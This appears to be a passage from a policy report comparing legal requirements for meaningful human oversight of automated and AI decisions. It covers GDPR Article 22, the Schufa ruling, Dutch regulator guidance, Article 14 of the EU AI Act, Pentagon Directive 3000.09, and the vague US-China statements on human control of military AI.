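| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | No, but it does not require a person to approve every shot |
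| Statements after the US-China talks | Human involvement or control, without a definition | Apparently yes |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article allows exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented, but they can then ask for a human to intervene. A decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the article. Companies therefore have a reason to add a human reviewer and to spend as little as possible on that reviewer.

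The EU's highest court has limited this loophole in a judgment about Schufa, a German credit agency. According to a letter published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), producing an automatically generated score can itself count as an automated decision if the decision on someone's application depends mainly on that score. This applies even if a person makes the final choice, such as a bank employee who almost always follows the score.

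The Dutch authority's advice on making human review meaningful, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. The guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not only the algorithm's output, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*. A doctor who sees two codes, or an officer told to check only a target's sex, could not meet that standard.

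Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people overseeing "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be able to understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Providers must also help these people stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an earlier draft of the Dutch guidance from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes human involvement under Article 14 as a protection against the harmful effects of algorithmic decisions.

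These requirements mostly cover how companies design a system and whom they assign to oversee it. The article does not set a minimum catch rate or require seeded tests, so a company might comply on paper while its reviewers approve everything. The EU has also postponed the requirements, which were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover weapons, and an ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

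The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a fixed level or require a person to approve each shot. Commanders can exercise judgment in advance by deciding where and when a system like Patriot may fire automatically. The directive also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and displays that are easy for them to understand. These would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003 more than another approval step.

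The most recent political statements are much vaguer. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes China's account, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither statement specified what a person must know, how long they must have to decide, or whether they must be able to refuse, so an officer who approved every target in a second would still be "involved".
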